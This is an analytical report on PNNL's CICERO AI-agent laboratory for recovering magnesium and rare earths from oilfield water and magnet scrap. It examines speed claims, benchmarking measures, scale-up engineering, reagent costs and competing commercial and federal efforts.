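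The agents' clearest contribution is faster planning, especially because they write the robot's code. A chemist who can't program might wait weeks for help, while one who already has a working script might only need to change the doses.

In the catalyst experiment by Yeow and colleagues, using a language model saved most of a working week, which is valuable but far less than months. According to Möller and colleagues, people spent 34.7 person-hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes per experiment. The model needed about one hour in total and got through experiments twice as fast. However, the people found a better catalyst. With the same number of experiments, they tried a wider variety of mixtures, while the model concentrated on a narrow group and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

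**Better choice of experiments.** Bayesian optimization helped design only one of the five plates, the second samarium plate. A chemist could use it too, since the software is widely available. However, Möller and colleagues point out that it usually requires programming and statistical skills that many scientists lack.

The agents' choice of starting doses may also have helped. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) reports that, in experiments on making thin films, starting conditions suggested by a language model gave better results than conditions spread evenly over the whole range, with the largest gains in the first few samples. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests a hybrid of a language model and Bayesian optimization. Möller and colleagues report that such hybrids beat Bayesian optimization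 alone, especially when the model's hypotheses guided the early experiments. CICERO's agents may improve its early results in a similar way, but PNNL hasn't tested this.

### How self-driving laboratories measure acceleration

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Researchers usually measure the benefit by running a second campaign with a reference method, such as picking conditions at random. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, describe two measures:

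acceleration factor = experiments the reference needs to reach a target ÷ experiments the tested method needs

enhancement factor = best result with the tested method ÷ best result with the reference, after the same number of experiments

If random testing takes 120 experiments to reach 85% purity and the software takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6, which is the median in the review. The reported values ranged from 1.3 to 100, and most of the comparisons were with random testing. Only two were with people, and both gave a factor of 1.3. In one of these, a simulated search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimization needed 10.

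People do worse when there are more variables. Adesiji and colleagues describe a test in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimizer tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher for the first five experiments, but the optimizer had overtaken them by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

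CICERO's problems were much simpler, with only one or two doses to vary. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage of choosing experiments cleverly peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks, because the reference method eventually covers the range too. A single plate with two variables has 48 experiments per variable, well past the peak.

The review also gives a formula for random testing. If F(y) is the share of all possible conditions that give a result of y or worse, the typical best result after n random trials satisfies

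F(y)ⁿ = ½

For 96 trials, F(y) is 0.993, so a single plate of randomly chosen doses would usually include a recipe that beats about 99.3% of all possible ones. With 12 trials, the figure is 94.4%. For a problem with one or two variables, most of the benefit comes from running a full plate of trials, and who or what picks the doses matters much less.

These measures are based on the number of experiments, but PNNL's claim is about days. For CICERO, the two are only weakly related. Cutting a plate from 96 trials to 16 would be a sixfold acceleration by these measures, but the solids would still have to sit in acid overnight, and the team would save only three or four hours of ICP-MS. Avoiding a second plate saves more than a day.

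How fast the method looks also depends heavily on the target. CICERO needed one plate to reach 85% samarium but two to reach 89%, so anyone who chooses the target after seeing the results can make the method look fast or slow. Stopping early can also make a method look faster than it is. The agent that Möller and colleagues tested used 23 experiments, compared with 50 in a campaign directed by people on the same equipment. But the agent's best yield was 58.8%, while the people reached 70.9%, and they had already reached 63.9% when they had spent as much on materials as the agent did.

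### Independent comment since May 2026

Other publications have mostly repeated the claim. The trade site AZoM ran the press release on 2 June under the headline *PNNL Deploys AI to Extract Critical Minerals in Days Instead of Years* (2026), which leaves out the months. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026), a scientific review, says CICERO cut optimization times from months to days but doesn't test this.

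Möller and colleagues are more critical of CICERO, though not of its speed. They note that its Bayesian optimization is part of a workflow built for separations and closely tied to its instruments and goals. If so, applying it to a different kind of problem would probably mean repeating some of the months of setup. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of CICERO or timed people working with the same liquids.

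### A comparison that would settle the claim

PNNL could test the claim by giving the same liquids to four groups, each with one more advantage than the last.

| Group | What the added advantage would measure |
|---|---|
| Chemists with test tubes | Starting point |
| Chemists with the robot | Running 96 trials at once |
| Agents with the robot, using evenly spaced doses | Planning by agents |
| Agents with the robot and Bayesian optimization | Better choice of later experiments |

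The liquids should be new to everyone and have no published recipe, or the test would partly measure who finds the right paper first. The chemists should be competent at separations but have had no part in building CICERO. They should also be free to use an ordinary chatbot, as many chemists now would. Otherwise the time SciLink appears to save could include time that any current language model would save.

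Before anyone starts, the organizers would set a target, such as 95% purity at 85% yield. They would measure the time from the arrival of the liquid until another person had repeated the winning recipe and confirmed the result. They would record calendar days, hours of human work and the number of plates, and list separately the time spent building and installing each system. Each group would need several attempts, because both chemists and language models vary. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Stiles and colleagues, 2026) already reports laboratory tests of recipes from people and language models, so this kind of study is practical.

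With three liquids and three attempts per group, there would be 36 campaigns. If each produced two plates of samples, analyzing them all would take an ICP-MS instrument about 10 to 15 days of continuous running. A smaller version with one liquid and only the two groups that have the robot but no Bayesian optimization would take six campaigns. It would still show how much time the agents save a chemist who already has the robot, which is the most important question. They would probably save a few days for a chemist who can program the robot and perhaps several weeks for one who can't.

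## What it would take to use the recipes in industry

In its press release, PNNL argues that CICERO "demonstrates industrial feasibility" because industry already uses the same cheap chemicals on a large scale. Ritchhart and colleagues make the same argument in the journal version. In the preprint, they had called the methods "readily scalable" without giving a reason.

The chemicals are certainly available, since suppliers sell sodium hydroxide and sulfuric acid by the tanker load. But a company would also need equipment that reproduces the laboratory result and a product worth more than the chemicals that go into it. The largest test so far used 20 milliliters of produced water, and the team acknowledges that stirred-tank and pilot trials still have to follow. On cost, the neodymium recipe looks good, while the magnesium and samarium recipes, as PNNL ran them, would probably use chemicals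 worth more than the product. (The calculations in this section are not in the paper.)

### From a well to a tank

In a well, all the liquid reacts for the same length of time. In a continuously stirred tank, fresh water and reagent flow in while a mixture of liquid and solid flows out, so some of the water leaves early. If the average stay in an ideal tank is an hour, about 10% of the water leaves within six minutes. Any magnesium still dissolved in that water is lost, and calcium that solidified near the inlet has had little time to dissolve again. Engineers can reduce the problem by connecting several tanks in a row.

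The reagent would also be stronger. The team's 20-milliliter test used 0.5 M sodium hydroxide, and a plant that copied it would need 450 liters of solution for every cubic meter of water. Suppliers usually ship sodium hydroxide as a 50% solution, and about 14 liters of that would be enough for the best dose from the plate. But the 50% solution is nearly 40 times as strong as the one in the test, so the patches around the inlet would be far more alkaline and could precipitate more calcium.

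**Filtering.** In the laboratory, a centrifuge spun the plates at 4,500 revolutions per minute for ten minutes. The force depends on the rotor, but if it was about 3,000 times gravity, this was equivalent to about three weeks of settling under normal gravity over the same distance. In a plant's tank, the solid would also have to settle through meters of liquid, compared with about a centimeter in a well. Larger grains would help, because a grain ten times as wide settles about 100 times as fast. A plant can grow them by returning some of the finished solid to the tank, so that new magnesium hydroxide forms on existing grains. The team scored its recipes on purity and yield and doesn't report grain size or filtering speed, so its best recipe could still produce a solid that filters slowly.

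Keeping the magnesium hydroxide pure would require rinsing brine out of the filtered solid. If the wet solid is 40% magnesium hydroxide by weight, the solid from one cubic meter of water would hold about 5.7 kilograms of brine, and the calcium and sodium in that brine would lower the purity from 99.4% to about 93%. Rinsing takes fresh water, which is scarce in many oilfields, and the used water adds to the waste.

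The feedstock will also change from week to week. The magnesium content of produced water in the Permian Basin, the largest US oilfield region, ranges from 200 to 4,000 milligrams per liter, according to *The Brine Is the Business* (Ghimire, 2026). At PNNL's best dose, treating that water would take 1 to 22 kilograms of sodium hydroxide per cubic meter. Ghimire, who works for a water-treatment company, argues that AI agents should adjust the treatment in real time, and mentions CICERO in the same article.

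CICERO can't currently do that because its samples have to sit in acid overnight before anyone can measure them. A pH probe connected to a pump would be simpler and much faster. But nobody measured the pH on the plate, so the recipe gives a dose rather than a pH target. A pilot trial could find the best pH for each water source, and the plant could then hold the tank at that pH as the magnesium content varied.

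Nearly all of the water remains after the magnesium comes out. The recipe removes 3.8 kilograms of solid from a cubic meter of water and adds 5.9 kilograms of sodium, roughly doubling the sodium in the Oklahoma water. The leftover brine is also strongly alkaline. Neutralizing it would take at least half a kilogram of hydrochloric acid per cubic meter. Otherwise, the brine would absorb carbon dioxide from the air and deposit calcium carbonate in pipes and disposal wells. Ghimire estimates that about 70% of the Permian Basin's produced water goes into such wells. PNNL fairly presents CICERO as a way to get valuable products from waste, but the magnesium recipe barely reduces the amount of waste.

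### The magnesium recipe per cubic meter

The paper gives enough information to work out how much sodium hydroxide the recipe uses:

- A cubic meter of the Oklahoma water contains 1.84 kilograms of magnesium, or 75.7 moles.
- At 3.4 moles of sodium hydroxide per mole of magnesium, it needs 257 moles, or 10.3 kilograms.
- At a yield of 86%, it produces 65.1 moles of magnesium hydroxide, or 3.8 kilograms.

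Each kilogram of product takes 2.7 kilograms of sodium hydroxide. The price-reporting agency Argus (2026) put US export prices for sodium hydroxide (caustic soda) at $460–490 per metric ton on 22 May 2026. Buyers in North America usually pay more. In February, Argus assessed the contract price there at $615–650 per short ton, or about $680–715 per metric ton.

No exchange quotes a price for magnesium hydroxide, but national figures allow a rough estimate. Merrill, in *Magnesium Compounds*, estimates that US producers made the equivalent of 450,000 metric tons of magnesium oxide in 2022, worth $460 million. That is about $706 per metric ton of hydroxide with the same magnesium content. Ghimire assumes a higher price of $3 per kilogram of magnesium, or $1,250 per metric ton of hydroxide.

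| | Price per metric ton | Amount per cubic meter of water | Cost or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium hydroxide, export price | $460–490 | 10.3 kg | $4.74–5.05 |
| Sodium hydroxide, contract price | About $680–715 | 10.3 kg | $7.00–7.40 |
| Magnesium hydroxide, 2022 average | About $706 | 3.8 kg | $2.68 |
| Magnesium hydroxide, Ghimire's price | About $1,250 | 3.8 kg | $4.75 |

At the 2022 average, the sodium hydroxide costs nearly twice as much as the product is worth, even at the lower export price. At Ghimire's price, it costs about as much as the product is worth, which leaves nothing for equipment, labor, energy or transport.

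Sodium hydroxide prices vary widely. Intratec's *Access October 2026 Caustic Soda Prices & Forecasts* (2026) reports that the US export price rose 40% in April 2026, to $583 per metric ton. War in the Persian Gulf had disrupted trade, and Argus reported in March that buyers were turning to American suppliers. In China, futures fell to a record low in October, below 1,700 yuan (roughly $240) per metric ton, according to 央广网's *烧碱期货创挂牌以来新低 业内称短期供需宽松格局难发生实质性扭转* (2026). Even at that price, the sodium hydroxide would cost about $2.50 per cubic meter of water, almost as much as the magnesium hydroxide is worth at the 2022 average price.

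A better dose wouldn't solve the problem either. Even a recipe that used exactly two moles of sodium hydroxide per mole of magnesium and recovered all the magnesium would use $630–670 worth of sodium hydroxide, at the May export price, for each metric ton of product, which is worth about $706.

An economic screening that used the price of magnesium metal would greatly overstate the recipe's value. Imported metal cost $3.13 a pound for most of 2025, according to Londono, so the magnesium from a cubic meter of the water would be worth about $11 as metal. But the recipe produces magnesium hydroxide, and turning that into metal takes a smelter and a great deal of energy.

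A producer could aim for more expensive grades of magnesium hydroxide, such as those used in flame retardants. Buyers of these grades usually care about crystal size and shape as well as purity, but the team has not published the size or shape of its crystals. The market is also small compared with the supply of water. The Permian Basin produces 26 million barrels of water a day, according to Ghimire. If 1% of that water matched the Oklahoma sample, the recipe would produce about 57,000 metric tons of magnesium hydroxide a year, equal to almost 9% of US output of magnesium compounds in 2022. An oilfield plant would also have to compete with producers that use seawater, which is practically unlimited.

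### Cheaper sources of hydroxide

Producers that extract magnesium from seawater normally use lime instead. Quicklime, or calcium oxide, reacts with water to form calcium hydroxide, which then exchanges its calcium for magnesium:

Ca(OH)₂ + Mg²⁺ → Mg(OH)₂ + Ca²⁺

Each unit of lime supplies two hydroxides, so 7.2 kilograms of quicklime could replace the 10.3 kilograms of sodium hydroxide. At an assumed price of $200 per metric ton, the quicklime would cost about $1.44 per cubic meter of water. It would cost less than the product is worth at the 2022 average price as long as quicklime stayed below about $370 per metric ton.

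The disadvantage of lime is a less pure product. Lime contains grit and unburned limestone, and it dissolves slowly, so magnesium hydroxide can coat the grains and trap unreacted lime inside. Lime would also raise the calcium in the Oklahoma water by about 40%. The purity would probably fall well below 99.4%, though how far would depend on the lime and the mixing.

The prompt allowed lime because it is a simple commodity chemical. But CICERO's robot is designed to measure out clear liquids and can't accurately dispense a lime slurry, which settles while the robot works. The laboratory's setup therefore favors sodium hydroxide, even though lime may be better for a plant. The team could test lime against sodium hydroxide in stirred beakers.

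Another option is to make sodium hydroxide from the salt in the leftover brine. Ghimire considers this the most valuable use of that salt, provided a buyer for the products is nearby. The standard process runs an electric current through purified brine and produces one metric ton of chlorine for every 1.1 metric tons of sodium hydroxide. Treating a cubic meter of the Oklahoma water this way would thus also produce more than nine kilograms of chlorine. Few oilfields have a customer for that much chlorine, and removing the calcium from the brine beforehand would add to the cost.

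### What the magnet recipes cost

The table gives the main quantities for one kilogram of each magnet, based on the leaching conditions that Ritchhart and colleagues describe. They don't give an oxalate dose in the paper's text, so the table uses the theoretical requirement plus 20%. The product values use the average 2025 prices of $69 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide and $2.82 a kilogram for samarium oxide.

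| Per kilogram of magnet | Neodymium-iron-boron | Samarium-cobalt |
|---|---|---|
| Acid solution | 10 liters | 50 liters |
| Sulfuric acid | 2.0 kg | 9.8 kg |
| Chemical that precipitates the rare earths | 0.5 kg sodium oxalate | 0.2–0.7 kg sodium bicarbonate |
| Sodium hydroxide to neutralize leftover acid first | None | 6.8 kg |
| Rare earth oxide recovered | 0.32 kg | 0.36–0.39 kg |
| Value of the oxide | About $22 | About $1 |

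The chemicals for the neodymium recipe would cost about $1 per kilogram of magnet, assuming round prices of $150 per metric ton for sulfuric acid and $1.50 per kilogram for sodium oxalate. Even at three times those prices, they would cost only about a seventh of what the oxide is worth, leaving plenty of money for other expenses. A recycler would probably worry more about the price of scrap and the cost of taking motors and hard drives apart.

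A plant would also have to deal with the iron and sulfate, nearly all of which remain in the liquid after the rare earths come out. Neutralizing the liquid with lime would take almost a kilogram of quicklime per kilogram of magnet and leave about four kilograms of dry solid waste, roughly three of gypsum and one of iron hydroxide. Some plants may be able to sell the iron sulfate for water treatment instead.

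Samarium looks much worse, because at the May export price the sodium hydroxide alone would cost more than $3 per kilogram of magnet, about three times as much as the samarium oxide is worth. Nearly all of this expense comes from the leaching step, because the team used about seven times as much acid as the magnet needed. Using 0.4 M acid instead of 2 M would still provide about a third more acid than necessary, and would cut the sodium hydroxide from 6.8 kilograms to about 0.4. But the magnet might dissolve more slowly, and the new liquid would need its own recipe.

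CICERO could find that recipe within days, but it would not have suggested using less acid, because its work starts after the magnet has dissolved. In this case, leaching affects the cost far more than anything the agents adjusted. Adding leaching to the search would be a sensible next step for PNNL, though it would take more work because each trial would need its own batch of powder and acid.

Most of the value of a samarium-cobalt magnet is in its cobalt. A kilogram of SmCo5 contains about 0.66 kilograms of cobalt, worth around $13 even at an assumed price of $20 a kilogram. The recipe leaves nearly all the cobalt in the liquid, and the team doesn't report recovering it. A recycler might therefore treat samarium as a by-product of purifying cobalt. Buyers who can't get samarium from China because of export controls might pay well above the average price, which would make recovering it more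 profitable.

### What companies already recover

PNNL acknowledges in its press release that recycling magnets and oilfield wastewater "have not yet been done on an industrial scale". For oilfield water, this was already doubtful when the release came out on 27 May 2026. The Texas company Element3 shipped the first commercial lithium carbonate from Permian Basin water in February, and LibertyStream began producing it at a water-handling site in Howard County, Texas, in April, according to Ghimire. These plants may be small, since neither Ghimire nor the national laboratories give production volumes, but they are commercial operations.

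Element3 licensed its technology in 2024 from a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to AZoCleantech's *Advanced Sorbent Technology Selectively Extracts Lithium Chloride From Complex Brines* (2026), a reprint of an article from that laboratory. The technology uses a sorbent, a solid that picks lithium out of the brine. Element3 made its first shipment two years after getting the license, which is quick, but the Oak Ridge team had developed the sorbent before licensing it.

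The lithium projects also show that a metal's gross value in the water can be misleading, because it leaves out the cost of extraction. Ghimire calculates that a barrel of concentrated Permian brine contains 5 cents' worth of lithium and 38 cents' worth of magnesium, yet companies started with lithium. At PNNL's dose, the sodium hydroxide for that barrel would cost 33–35 cents at the export price, and the magnesium recovered would be worth about 33 cents. A sorbent, by contrast, can be reused many times before it wears out.

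Companies were already recycling magnets before the press release. Noveon Magnetics in Texas makes new magnets from old ones, and Chinese recyclers have long recovered rare earths from magnet factory scrap on a large scale. USA Rare Earth's Colorado plant followed in July.

PNNL's statement is easier to defend if it refers to these particular recipes. For instance, no company appears to be selling magnesium hydroxide precipitated from US oilfield wastewater. But as a general statement, it gives the impression that CICERO has no competition, when its recipes would have to compete with methods that companies already use.

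### Federal money for larger trials

In August 2026, the Department of Energy selected nine projects, worth $162 million in total, for funding at the stage of development that CICERO's recipes haven't reached. The projects cover scandium, copper, antimony and rare earths, among others. The selections aren't final awards, and the department can still cancel them during negotiations.

The department rates projects by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in normal operation).

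| Type of project | Companies selected | Readiness level at the start | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already tested at bench scale | Anactisis, Still Bright, Nusano, SiTration | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Already tested at pilot scale | Thompson Creek Metals, Felix Gold, DISA Technologies, Alcoa, Trigg Minerals | 6 or 7 | 7 or 8 |

The magnesium recipe might just qualify as level 4 because of the 20-milliliter test. The magnet recipes are probably a level lower, since the team reports testing them only in wells. PNNL isn't one of the nine recipients, and the announcement doesn't mention CICERO. The national laboratories have a smaller program of their own. Smith (2026) reports in *DOE’s Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation Announces $29.5 Million* that the department chose 17 of the laboratories' mining projects for it in September.

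PNNL already has access to places where it could run larger tests. It is a partner in the extraction and separation center of METALLIC, a group of facilities that nine national laboratories opened in 2025 to help companies take mineral technologies from the laboratory to pilot plants. The center can test a new step as part of a complete recovery process, according to the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL, 2026). That would suit the magnesium recipe, since filtering, washing and brine disposal are its least tested parts. In June, Argonne National Laboratory started a similar effort, the National Science-at-Scale Collaborative, to help companies move critical-materials technologies into production (Chemical Online, *Argonne And The Department Of Energy Launch New Partnership*).

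The federal government is also funding other AI projects much like CICERO. In July, SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California announced one with the University of Southern California (Anderson, 2026, *SLAC to lead Genesis Mission AI project to recover critical metals*). It is part of the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's national program for AI in science. Several AI agents with different specialties will propose ways to recover cobalt, nickel and manganese from used lithium-ion batteries, and researchers will test the proposals over several rounds in nine months. The announcement doesn't give the project's budget.

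The SLAC team aims for a purity of at least 80%. CICERO reached a higher purity with all three of its liquids, but battery waste is a different and possibly harder mixture. The SLAC plan improves on PNNL's trials by including a comparison with conventional literature searches and recovery methods. If the work started soon after the announcement, results could come in spring 2027.

PNNL is also one of twelve national laboratories in Critical Minerals and Materials to Unlock Supply, a broader Genesis Mission project that uses AI to look for promising technologies and likely problems from mining to manufacturing. In Ames National Laboratory's *AI-Powered National Lab collaboration launches to secure U.S. critical minerals supply*, one of the project's leaders promises "hundreds of experiments in days instead of years", much like PNNL's own claim.

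As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced that it uses a CICERO recipe. PNNL's press release mentions "industry partners" but names none, and PNNL lists no outside users on its page about the laboratory that runs on CICERO. Companies sometimes keep such work confidential, so a private trial is possible. The neodymium recipe would be the easiest to sell on cost, but a magnet recycler could take much the same recipe from a 2023 paper by Klemettinen and colleagues. PNNL would have more to offer a recycler whose scrap changes often and who needs a new dose for each batch.
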